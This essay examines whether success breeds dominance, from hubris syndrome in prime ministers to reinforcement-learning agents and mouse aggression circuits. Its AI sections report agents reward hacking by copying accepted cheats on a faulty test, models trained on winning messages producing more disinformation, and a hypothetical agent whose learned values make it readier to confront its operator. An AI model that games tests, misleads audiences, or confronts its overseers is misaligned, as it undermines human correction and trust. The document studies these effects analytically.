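Selten thinks the biggest challenge is distinguishing hubris syndrome from other disorders, especially narcissistic personality disorder, which normally begins by early adulthood. He argues that most people with hubris syndrome probably functioned well before they had power, since it is hard to win elections while showing contempt for others. But he has no data on this, and leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to agree to be studied. For the same reason, nobody has run the usual test of whether clinicians agree on who has it, in which several experts observe the same interview.

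He proposes following successful young politicians and business leaders over time, or having experts monitor heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. The first plan could reveal a change, although few of the young politicians would reach high office. The second would start too late to record what the leaders were like before.

Other critics reject the medical approach altogether. Russell quotes Seamus MacSuibhne, who considers it a political problem when leaders grow out of control, and a mistake to treat it as a disease. Simon Wessely, another psychiatrist, warned against pejorative labels for difficult people. He also asked whether the best insights of Owen, who led a party that opposed Thatcher's at the 1987 election, came from his work as a doctor or as a politician. *It's Not Just Others*, a chapter in a 2016 book on power, argues that hubris is the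 extreme end of normal narcissism and status-seeking, and compares it to extreme height, which can cause medical problems without being a syndrome.

Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen (2016), in *The Psychopathology of Power*, distinguish whether power changes people from whether that change is a disorder. The feedback loop depends only on whether power changes people. Even a small, healthy change in personality could drive the loop if its effect were strong enough and made further success more likely.

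### Prime ministers' pronouns

Parliaments keep transcripts from every year of a leader's career, so researchers can look for changes in a leader's speech without relying on biographers. Garrard and colleagues compared Thatcher and Blair, who were said to meet the criteria for hubris syndrome, with John Major, who governed between them and was not said to.

They used three measures. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a speaker's words are, and they expected it to rise if a leader became impulsive. If a speaker uses each word with probability p, then

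entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

A speaker who used only four words, all equally often, would have an entropy of 2 bits. If one word made up half the speech and the other three a sixth each, the entropy would fall to about 1.8 bits. The second measure was whether each word became more or less common the longer the leader stayed in office. The third, keyness, compares how often a word appears in two sets of texts.

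Entropy fluctuated in the language of Thatcher, Major and Blair, but in Thatcher's and Blair's it rose consistently during periods when the researchers considered them hubristic. The ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's terms than at any point in Major's. In Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013), Garrard calls hubris syndrome "a radical change in a person's outlook, style and attitude". But the difference in pronoun use lasted throughout their terms, so it looks more like a stable trait than an acquired one.

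Some of the changes over time were the opposite of those predicted. "I" and "me" were among the words that increased most consistently during Blair's premiership, and "we shall" became less common in both Thatcher's and Blair's speech. The paper also tracked many words in only three leaders, so some will rise or fall by chance. Owen co-wrote the paper, so its dating of the hubristic periods was not independent of his theory.

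Major is also a questionable comparison. Brown and James searched prime ministers' party conference speeches from 1946 to 2024 for claims to have personally decided policy, such as "I" followed by "decided" or "chose". The largest jump in such claims came with Major. If he said "I" more because he was claiming more personal control, his low ratio of "we" to "I" was not a sign of modesty.

The six prime ministers who made the most personal claims all served after Thatcher, which suggests that ideas about the job changed. Liz Truss ranked first, based on one speech in her 49-day premiership, so years in power cannot explain her score. Boris Johnson scored lower than the famously self-effacing Clement Attlee because his speeches contained so little policy. Brown and James also warn against counting "I" without considering its context. For example, Harold Wilson once used it seven times in a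 few lines to explain why he did not try to instruct local councillors.

*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same marker in 454 short parliamentary replies and remarks by four Hungarian prime ministers. The researchers chose exchanges that speechwriters probably had not prepared. Hungarian speakers often drop the pronoun and show "I" or "we" in the verb ending, so the researchers counted both pronouns and verb endings.

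| Prime minister | Term | "We" share of pronouns | "We" share of verbs | Pronouns counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán | 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% | 57 |
| Péter Medgyessy | 2002–2004 | 31% | 32% | 58 |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% | 26 |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% | 84 |
| Gordon Bajnai | 2009–2010 | 38% | 36% | 42 |
| Viktor Orbán | 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% | 203 |
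| Viktor Orbán | 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% | 229 |

Gyurcsány and Orbán, the two leaders who served more than one term, both said "we" more in their second, which Magyari and colleagues think probably reflects growing hubris. Because each man is compared with himself, lasting differences between leaders cannot explain the rise. But Gyurcsány's first-term figure rests on about six uses of "we". Orbán's second term came after eight years in opposition and two lost elections, so his increase followed defeats as well as a victory.

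After Orbán won another two-thirds majority, his use of "we" did not rise further. Magyari and colleagues suggest that his hubris had stayed at its peak, which would mean it had saturated. The share of "we" among his verbs fell slightly, though the evidence for a fall is borderline (p = 0.052). In either case, the data do not show escalation with each new win.

"We" is an ambiguous marker of hubris. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that high-status people generally use it more, perhaps because they pay more attention to their group. *Power through 'Us'* reports that in Australian elections, the candidate who used "we" and "us" more won about 80% of the time. If "we" helps politicians win, leaders who reach office and stay there will tend to use it more, even if power has not changed them. The Australian researchers also had two people judge whether each "we" meant the nation, the government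 or the speaker's party. None of these is the royal "we", in which a speaker means only "I".

Researchers have since trained computers to recognize hubris in executives' speech (Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith, 2022, *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*). Such a program can save human judges a lot of work. But it learns from examples that people have labeled as hubristic or not, so its success cannot show that the labels are right.

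### Power in the laboratory

Experimenters can make randomly chosen people feel powerful. In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi asked people to write about a time they had power over someone or a time someone had power over them. They then showed the participants videos of a hand squeezing a ball. Watching a movement normally makes the viewer's motor system slightly more excitable, an effect called motor resonance. The researchers measured this effect by stimulating the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse and recording the response in a hand muscle.

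People who had recalled having power showed less motor resonance, a muscle response to watching a stranger's hand, than those who had recalled lacking it. This is weak evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that power damages empathy. The experiment involved only a few dozen people and did not test whether power makes leaders contemptuous of their cabinet colleagues.

Other early experiments linked power to risk-taking. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky found in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006) that people who felt powerful were more optimistic and made riskier choices. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported from a study of 42 participants that holding an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 participants in 2015.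 The poses made people say they felt more powerful, but had no detectable effect on their hormones or their willingness to take risks.

The evidence that power makes people worse at seeing others' point of view has also weakened. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project that repeated ten psychology experiments with students at about 20 universities, found that feeling powerful had practically no effect on perspective-taking.

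These failures count against the idea that a brief feeling of power reliably changes behavior, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of years of real power. *Power and Autistic Traits* suggests that power strengthens tendencies that were already stronger than average, rather than transforming people. An experiment with randomly chosen students could easily miss such an effect if few of them had those tendencies.

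### Other reasons leaders seem to change

Selten may be too optimistic in arguing that contemptuous people rarely win elections. Politicians can hide contempt from voters, and voters may mistake overconfidence for competence, as company boards may when they promote executives. Selection can also continue in office if domineering leaders last longer than others. Suppose 20% of leaders are domineering from their first day and nobody changes. If domineering leaders have an 85% chance of surviving each year in office and the others have a 75% chance, then about 40% of those still in office after eight years will be domineering. Time in office would then be associated with hubris without having caused it.

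Biographers also know how a leader's career ended, which can bias their judgment of his earlier behaviour. Lloyd George was widely admired as the man who won the First World War, but by 1922 his reputation had collapsed. Russell quotes the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook's verdict that "his virtues turned to failings". Lloyd George may have become arrogant, or the self-confidence that had helped in war may have done harm in peacetime, in which case his circumstances had changed more than he had. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking people to rate diaries and minutes written before the outcome was known, with names and dates removed.

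Leaders also get older in office. Thatcher was 53 when she became prime minister and 65 when she left. Some people become more stubborn or less patient between those ages without holding any power. Comparing leaders who took office at different ages would help separate the effects of age and power.

Illness can also change leaders and the way they speak. Before his work on hubris, Garrard analyzed Harold Wilson's answers at prime minister's questions across Wilson's terms in office. The University of Southampton's *Changing language in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches* (2008) reports that the earliest stages of Alzheimer's disease may have contributed to Wilson's resignation in 1976. Brown and James write that he had already decided in 1974 to retire at 60. Anthony Eden, who led Britain into the Suez crisis of 1956, had recurrent fevers after a failed operation and was taking pills that combined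 an amphetamine with a barbiturate.

Owen and Davidson's exclusion rule is meant to remove some of these cases, but leaders often hide their illnesses. Kennedy kept his Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, secret throughout his presidency. *Hubris syndrome*, an essay in the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, questions how pure the syndrome can be when depression, mania and alcoholism so often accompany it.

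Finally, a leader can lose touch with reality because of what other people do. Brown and James observe that unelected aides gain influence when a prime minister takes more decisions personally, so these aides tend to be the keenest supporters of a stronger leader. Ministers who want to keep their jobs may also stay quiet. Suppose seven advisers all think a plan is bad. If each has a 50% chance of speaking up, the leader will almost certainly hear an objection, but if each has only a 10% chance, the leader will hear none about 48% of the time. The leader may then go ahead with the plan without having become any more reckless. Dismissing objections is therefore better evidence of hubris than never hearing them.

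## Success-reinforced aggression in learning machines

Winning could make an artificial agent more aggressive, even though it has no testosterone. In reinforcement learning, actions followed by reward become more likely. If attacking a rival brings a reward, the agent attacks more often. It then wins more often against rivals that give way, and has fewer chances to learn that yielding or sharing would have brought more reward.

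### One step of learning

An agent's policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action. Policy-gradient methods adjust this rule according to the rewards that actions bring. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe an update that, for a single action, comes down to

new θ = old θ + α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, r is the reward, and α sets the step size. The baseline, b, is the reward against which r is compared, often the average reward the agent expects. π(a) is the probability of the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

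Suppose an agent can only attack or yield, and its chance of attacking is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the S-shaped curve from the Bonabeau model. The gradient is then 1 − p after an attack and −p after yielding. If θ starts at 0, the agent initially attacks half the time. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0, an attack that earns 5 points raises θ by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the chance of another attack to 56%. The table shows this update and those for the three other possible outcomes.

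| Agent | Rival | Reward | Change in θ | New chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Yields | 5 | +0.25 | 56% |
| Attacks | Attacks | −10 | −0.50 | 38% |
| Yields | Yields | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Yields | Attacks | −2 | +0.10 | 52% |

One win makes the agent more aggressive, but one damaging fight more than reverses the increase. Giving way to an attacker also makes the agent slightly more aggressive, the opposite of a loser effect, because the penalty for yielding makes it less likely to yield again. This increase almost disappears with a baseline of −1.75, the average of the four rewards. Nothing in the update represents rank or fighting ability, so an agent could learn to attack without a dominance drive or a higher opinion of itself.

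### Fewer alternatives

As the agent becomes more likely to attack, it tries yielding less often, from about 44 times in 100 contests at a 56% chance of attacking to about once at 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in training a search agent. Over 250 training steps, the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.188 to 0.070, and the agent stopped exploring. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some popular training algorithms are prone to this collapse and others resist it, so whether an agent stops trying alternatives depends partly on which algorithm its engineers choose.

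An agent can even get stuck on the worse option. Chung and colleagues trained agents to choose between an option worth 1 point and one worth nothing. They set the baseline at −1, so even the worthless option counted as a success. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 out of 100 runs settled on the worthless option. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after unlikely actions. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that plain policy gradient cannot keep choosing a worse action forever, although escaping from one may take a long time.

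Reinforcement can also concentrate success without fighting. *Selection as Power* (2026) simulates a system that repeatedly selects one of several agents. With unconstrained reinforcement, the most frequently selected agent's share of selections approached 100%. When the system had to keep some competition between agents, that share leveled off at a lower value.

### Pecking orders among artificial agents

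The rewards in the table come from *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), in which Rachum, Nakar and colleagues trained groups of six agents, each with its own neural network, on a game called Chicken Coop. In every episode, the game paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round in which each agent chose to attack or yield. An agent could see only which opponent it faced, not earlier results, its own rank or other agents' contests, so past wins could affect it only through changes to its network.

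Attacking is better when the rival usually yields. If the rival attacks with probability q, attacking earns an average of 5 − 15q and yielding earns −2q, so attacking is better when q is below 5/13, or about 38%. Suppose luck leaves one agent attacking 30% of the time and the other 50%. The second agent now does better by attacking more, and the first does better by yielding more. Each change reinforces the other, until the second agent always attacks and the first always yields. What looks like growing aggression in the winner therefore depends partly on the loser learning to yield.

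Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups, which formed 248 different hierarchies. Luck seems to have determined which agents ranked highest, since 300 random draws from the 720 possible linear rankings of six agents would give about 245 different ones. All but 17 of the 248 hierarchies were linear, whereas only about 2% of groups would have formed linear hierarchies if each pair had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss.

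The experiment did not test whether winning by itself made an agent more aggressive toward a new opponent. The linear rankings hint at such an effect, because they could arise if beating one opponent made an agent more likely to attack the others. But the networks started with random settings, so some agents may have been more inclined to attack everyone from the beginning. Self-selection causes the same problem in animal experiments.

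In a second experiment, which offers better evidence, Rachum and colleagues put untrained newcomers with agents from an established group and then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched the old hierarchy about 80% of the time in the median group, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The experienced agents could influence the newcomers only by attacking them or yielding to them. To reproduce the old order among themselves, the newcomers must have applied what they learned from the experienced agents to contests with one another. Suppose newcomers that did better against the experienced agents always dominated those that did worse, and chance decided the remaining pairs. The newcomers would then reproduce 75% of the old relationships on average, so this kind of carry-over could explain most of the result.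 It would be a winner effect, a loser effect or both, but the experiment cannot show which.

Much of the learning was still specific to each opponent. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to tell who they were facing, the difference in aggression within pairs shrank. In the Bonabeau model, by contrast, hierarchies form without agents recognizing each other.

*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* comes closer to a direct test, using simulated animals that also learn by reinforcement. After a season in groups of eight, each survivor met an inexperienced stranger of equal fighting ability. Top-ranked animals had an advantage, but low-ranked ones had a noticeably larger disadvantage. So reinforcement learning can produce a winner effect and a stronger loser effect without hormones.

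The size of these effects depended mainly on how much the animals generalized. Each animal's tendency to attack combined a general part, with weight f, and a part specific to the opponent, with weight 1 − f. Under the policy-gradient update above, the effect of a win on the tendency to attack a stranger, relative to its effect on the tendency to attack the beaten rival, is

f² / (f² + (1 − f)²)

The effect on strangers is half as large at f = 0.5 and a tenth as large at f = 0.25. Engineers might therefore limit the spread of learned aggression more by reducing generalization than by reducing the reward for a win, though an agent that generalizes less would also learn other things more slowly.

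When the researchers removed both injury and the risk of death from the same simulation, the animals kept fighting and never settled into ranks. A software agent that loses nothing by fighting may likewise keep fighting.

### From apples to a reward for winning

In earlier experiments, agents learned aggression even when winning a fight earned them nothing. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

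That aggression was a means of getting apples, so it depended on circumstances. A dominance drive would reward winning itself. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated creatures that compete for bricks. At first, the winner of a fight gained only indirectly, because the loser dropped its brick and could not act for up to 50 seconds. The designer wanted more fighting and added a direct reward for winning, and the creatures fought more. Creatures with such a reward would have a reason to fight even when there were plenty of bricks.

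More recent experiments do not show aggression rising without limit. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), agents that started in identical positions settled into unequal roles, one more assertive than the other. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) simulates fish that lose points when another fish bites them. Across 20 training runs, the fish learned to avoid almost all of these losses, although larger fish generally still got more food.

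*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) reports that in a harvesting game, some members of an alliance suddenly began firing at others more often, then settled at a lower rate. One member typically remained about three times as aggressive as its allies. These agents' rewards were based on resources and social preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents rewarded directly for dominance.

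### When language models see something succeed

Training changes a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and affects every later conversation. The text of a conversation can also change what the model does next, but a new conversation starts from the same weights. Only a change in weights resembles the lasting changes in the brains of winning mice.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents whose weights did not change. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code just to pass the tests. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with each submission labeled accepted or rejected.

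Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents were mostly responding to someone else's success, whereas a winner effect requires an agent's own. Vaid came closer to testing for one by presenting the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 then cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared under a teammate's name. Past success therefore seems to have encouraged repetition, but an agent's own success did not encourage it more than a teammate's.

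The cheat also showed agents how to pass the test, which may explain much of the effect. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. So approval mattered, but most agents still copied the method without it.

The effect could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation history. A system that keeps its agents' full history could make the effect last much longer without any training.

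The study shows that evidence of success can make a forbidden action more likely, which is one thing success-reinforced aggression would require. It does not show dominance, because the agents cheated on a test without threatening anyone or gaining priority over their teammates.

Language models also tend to repeat successful moves in games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) classified the strategies of several models in repeated games. GPT-4o's most common strategy, at 34%, was to repeat a move after a good result and switch after a bad one. But this strategy can reinforce cooperation as easily as aggression. GPT-4o was also consistently uncooperative less often than the other models.

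### Betting after wins and losses

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how six language models responded to their own wins. The models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could bet between $5 and $100.

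When models chose their own stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. The rise after a loss is larger partly because a loss shrinks the balance, so the same bet becomes a larger share of it. Suppose a model bets $10 of its $100. If it wins, it has $120, and a 28% larger share is a bet of about $15. If it loses, it has $90, and a 58% larger share is about $14, so the two increases are similar in dollars.

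The averages also exaggerate escalation, because Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero. A model that picked 10% or 15% of its balance at random each time, regardless of the result, would show an average rise of 12.5% on this measure. The 28% figure is higher, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much winning raised the share.

Other results suggest that losses are the main danger. The small model LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and had to keep it, but in 85% when it could change its stake each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom to chase losses.

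Like cheating, betting on a slot machine is not dominance, since the machine has no rank to lose. Still, the study shows that an internal signal used to monitor an agent's aggression may be useless for reducing it. In two models, Lee and colleagues found internal signals that partly predicted how aggressively the model would bet, but altering those signals did not change its bets. Altering a different internal pattern, which they built by comparing bold bets with cautious ones, did change them.

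### Training on the winners

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when success changes a model's weights. Two small language models wrote competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model only on its winning messages. This is close to a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for winning, 0 for losing and no baseline.

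Training made the models somewhat more persuasive, but it also increased harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, disinformation in one model's election messages rose from 5.7% to 7.0%, despite instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in the other model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6%. Rewarding models for winning can thus strengthen bad behavior that helps them win, but it does not strengthen all bad behavior in every setting.

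Such training might strengthen hostility. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports that language models arguing in a toxic style won more debates than expected by chance. One model won 61% of the time when arguing for a proposal. Another, however, won less often with moderate or heavy toxicity than with mild toxicity or none. Training on the winners of such debates might therefore make a model ruder up to a point, but the study did not test this.

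Rank can affect language models even without a contest. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of the same model rate movie reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. A copy labeled "junior trainee" moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for a copy labeled as a senior expert and team leader. The senior label had no such effect when it was given to the weaker of two different models. Neither copy had earned its rank by winning, and deference to expertise is closer to prestige than to dominance.

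### Where a copied status drive would sit

Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as having two parts. The learning subsystem, which corresponds to areas such as the cortex and striatum, builds up knowledge, plans and values from experience. The steering subsystem, which corresponds mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that supply rewards for things like eating when hungry.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses this division to explain why humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Their learning subsystems have much the same structure, but their steering subsystems reward different things. The steering subsystem also has its own senses, including a largely innate visual system, so it can respond to some events before the learning subsystem can interpret them.

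In Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes contrasts "social-instinct AGI", which has copies of human social drives, with "controlled AGI". A copied status drive would belong in the steering subsystem of a social-instinct AGI. Since he thinks status is too abstract to be an innate goal, the drive would have to reward something simpler, such as signs that another individual admires the agent or is backing down. Engineers would need to build a detector for those signs.

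| Part of the agent | What it does | Could winning change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Recognizes signs of admiration or submission | Yes, if it relies on learned concepts |
| Innate drive | Turns those signs into reward | Only if engineers allow it to adapt |
| Learned values | Predict how rewarding a situation or plan will be | Yes |
| World model | Predicts what will happen, including who will give way | Yes |
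| Policy | Chooses what to do | Yes |

A win against one opponent could raise the learned value of confronting others, even if the drive itself never changed. Suppose the agent confronts another machine, which backs down, and the drive supplies 1 unit of reward. The agent had predicted a reward of 0, so the prediction error is 1. If the agent represents the situation by two features, "confrontation" and "machine", and learning adds 0.1 to the value of each, the value of confronting a machine rises from 0 to 0.2. Confronting a human operator shares only the "confrontation" feature, so its value rises to 0.1, although the agent has never tried it.

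The agent would now be more inclined to confront its operator, but an engineer who inspected the drive would find it unchanged. Deleting the drive would not immediately make the agent less confrontational, because the learned values would remain until new experience corrected them. The mice that kept fighting after researchers blocked dopamine release may be a biological parallel.

A faithful copy might not have a fixed drive either. Byrnes's steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus, which contains the VMHvl, the attack area that repeated winning altered in mice. If engineers copied the circuit's wiring but not its ability to change, the agent would learn to value winning. If they copied both, winning could also increase the reward or the impulse that the drive produces.

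## Whether a never-defeated agent's dominance drive levels off or keeps growing

If engineers copied a dominance circuit along with its ability to change, each win could strengthen the agent's drive a little. Whether the strengthening would ever stop depends on the update rule, the formula that turns one more win into a new dominance score. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 0 and wins every contest. Its score, F, might follow any of these rules:

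- **Fixed steps:** each win adds 0.5.
- **Proportional fading:** 10% of the score fades, then the win adds 0.5.
- **Surprise:** each win adds 0.5 × (1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) is the agent's expected chance of beating an average rival with a score of 0.
- **Capped fading:** 10% of the score fades, but never more than 0.3 per contest, then the win adds 0.5.

| Rule | After 10 wins | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 100 further rounds without contests |
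|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 5 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Proportional fading | 3.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Surprise | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Capped fading | 3.3 | 21 | 201 | 171 |

Whether the score levels off is a separate question from whether it comes back down. With both fixed steps and the surprise rule, the score has no upper limit and does not come back down. Under the surprise rule, though, its growth slows almost to a stop. Each tenfold increase in wins adds only about 2.3 points, so 10,000 wins bring the score to 8.5.

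With proportional fading, the score has a setpoint of 0, but it holds at 5 while the wins continue, because fading then removes 10% of 5, exactly what the next win adds. With capped fading, the score has no ceiling. It eventually climbs by 0.2 per win but falls by 0.3 per idle round, so coming down takes about two-thirds as long as rising did.

### What the rules would mean in an animal

If each win raised an animal's dominance drive by a fixed amount, the thousandth win would change the animal as much as the first, and none of the effect would wear off. Many early models of the winner effect raise an animal's fighting ability after each win, as Perkes and Laskowski point out. That might be realistic for a while if winning brings food and the winner grows. But bodies stop growing, and connections between nerve cells cannot strengthen forever.

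*Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited* calls proportional fading a fading memory. The level at which the score settles depends on how often the animal fights. If 10% of the score fades per day instead of per contest, it settles at 5 with one win a day but at about 48 with ten.

Capped fading comes from the original Bonabeau model of group hierarchies. Miyaguchi and colleagues explain that the score F in this model falls at a rate of μ × tanh(F), which never exceeds μ, however high the score is. The human body clears alcohol in a similar way, at a nearly constant rate once someone has drunk more than a little. With capped fading, the score of an agent that always wins grows without limit if its wins add more than the cap removes. If each win added only 0.25, the score would settle at 2.5.

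*Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* reports that the way animals forget can determine whether a simulated group changes from equality to hierarchy. To find out how real animals forget, researchers could compare how fast the effects of three wins and thirty wins fade. Both effects would halve in the same time if fading is proportional, but the effect of thirty wins would take much longer to halve if fading is capped.

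### When a win is no longer news

The surprise rule is a simple form of learning from prediction error. Before its first contest, the agent expects to win half the time, so a win exceeds its expectation by 0.5 and adds 0.25 to its score. After 100 wins, it expects to win 98% of the time, and another win adds only 0.01. But a win can never be worse than expected, so winning never lowers the score. When the prediction error is zero, the agent stops learning but keeps what it has already learned.

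It is reasonable for the agent to grow slightly more confident with each win. In the earlier example of an animal that estimates its ability by its share of wins, 1,000 straight wins would give an estimate of 1,001/1,002, or a score of 6.9, a little above the 6.2 that the surprise rule gives. Even a learner that gave every success double weight, like an executive with a strong self-attribution bias, would score only about 0.7 higher.

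When surprise is combined with proportional fading, the score settles at about 1.2, so an agent that has never lost expects to win only 76% of the time. Forgetting would then limit the agent's confidence, but it would also make the agent underestimate how often it has won.

Perkes and Laskowski simulated a test that could distinguish fixed steps from learning that accounts for uncertainty. Their simulated animals had up to 50 contests, alternating wins against smaller rivals with losses to larger ones, before a staged win. Experience weakened the effect of the staged win in animals that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the effect stayed strong in animals using a simpler rule that ignored how much experience they already had. Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, had also predicted that winner and loser effects should change with age and experience.

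The experiment on 480 fish contests partly fits this idea. Among killifish that had lost a month earlier, a recent win made them readier to display and attack, and they won more of the contests that did not become physical. Among killifish that had won a month earlier, a recent win had no detectable effect on any of these, according to *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*. A recent loss still made these earlier winners lose more of the non-physical contests, as expected if a fish that expects to win learns less from a win than from a loss.

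But the surprise rule predicts a much smaller difference. A win would add 0.28 to the score of an animal with one earlier loss and 0.22 to that of an animal with one earlier win. Something else probably contributed. For example, each fish met an opponent with the same result from a month earlier, so the opponents' confidence also differed between the two groups.

*Dopamine modulation of aggression*, a review, describes how dopamine release in the lateral septum of mice responds strongly when an inexperienced fighter meets an intruder. The response shrinks as the mouse gains experience, yet the mouse remains highly aggressive. According to the review, dopamine weakens a network of cells that would otherwise block signals promoting attack, and with experience the network weakens even without dopamine. This explanation differs from a vanishing prediction error, which the shrinking response resembles.

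Dopamine also rises in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when a mouse attacks and wins. Measuring whether that rise shrinks over a long winning streak would test more directly whether winning becomes predictable.

Even under the surprise rule, growth becomes very slow only if the rivals stay the same. If every new rival has the same score as the agent, the agent always expects an even fight. Each win then adds 0.25, and the score reaches 250 after 1,000 wins. The agent is beating stronger and stronger opponents, so its confidence is justified.

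Weak rivals have the opposite effect if the agent recognizes that they are weak. Against rivals with a score of −3, 100 wins raise the agent's score to only about 1.2. If the agent mistakes them for average rivals, the same wins raise its score to 3.9, and it overrates itself.

### Used to winning, or used to the rival?

A mouse that stops escalating may have got used to its opponent rather than to winning. In *Modulation of aggression by social novelty recognition memory*, Villegas and Siegelbaum (2025) put an intruder in each male mouse's home cage on five consecutive days. Eight of the aggressive males met a new intruder each day, and nine met the same one every time. Attacks escalated against new intruders but stayed level against the familiar one.

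Villegas and Siegelbaum attribute the level trend to two opposing effects. Winning made the mice more aggressive, while familiarity with the intruder made them less so. In another group, aggression was steady from the third day to the fifth, then jumped when a new intruder arrived on the sixth. The mice were evidently more ready to attack a new rival than their steady aggression toward the familiar one suggested.

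Familiarity with an opponent can reduce aggression within an hour or two. The dopamine review describes an experiment by Winslow and Miczek in which aggressive mice met the same intruder ten times, for five minutes each with five-minute breaks, and their attacks fell steeply. A never-defeated agent that faced the same few rivals for years might therefore seem to have calmed down, then become aggressive again when a stranger appeared.

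### A growing score behind steady behavior

An agent with a score of 5 expects to beat an average rival 99.3% of the time, so raising its score to 500 adds less than one percentage point. Against a rival with a score of 10, however, a score of 5 gives it less than a 1% chance of winning, while a score of 50 makes victory almost certain. Growth in the score may therefore have no visible effect until the agent meets a stronger rival. The mice showed a similar pattern, in that artificially strengthening their attack circuit made no lasting difference against small intruders but did against a larger male.

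Confidence also has a limited effect on who wins. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, effort makes up only 30% of an animal's wager and cannot exceed 1. If two animals of size 0.5 meet, and one is certain of winning while the other expects an even fight, their wagers are 0.65 and 0.5, and the confident animal wins about 90% of the time. More confidence would not improve its chances, because its effort is already at the maximum.

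With repeated wins, some behaviors level off before others. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that male olive fruit flies with two wins fought longer than males with one, but did not fight more intensely or win more often. The effect would therefore seem to level off after one win if only win rate were measured, but to keep growing if duration were measured.

Researchers could measure the drive by making animals work for a fight. The dopamine review describes mice that learned to press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker male. If the mice were willing to press more times for each fight as their winning streak grew, their motivation would be rising even if their attacks looked the same.

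### Mice that won for weeks

The animals closest to a never-defeated agent are male mice that win every day for several weeks. Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues (2025), in *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, kept pairs of males in cages with a perforated partition, so they could see and smell each other but not fight. Once a day for 20 days, the researchers removed the partition for up to ten minutes. They then left the partition in place for 14 days.

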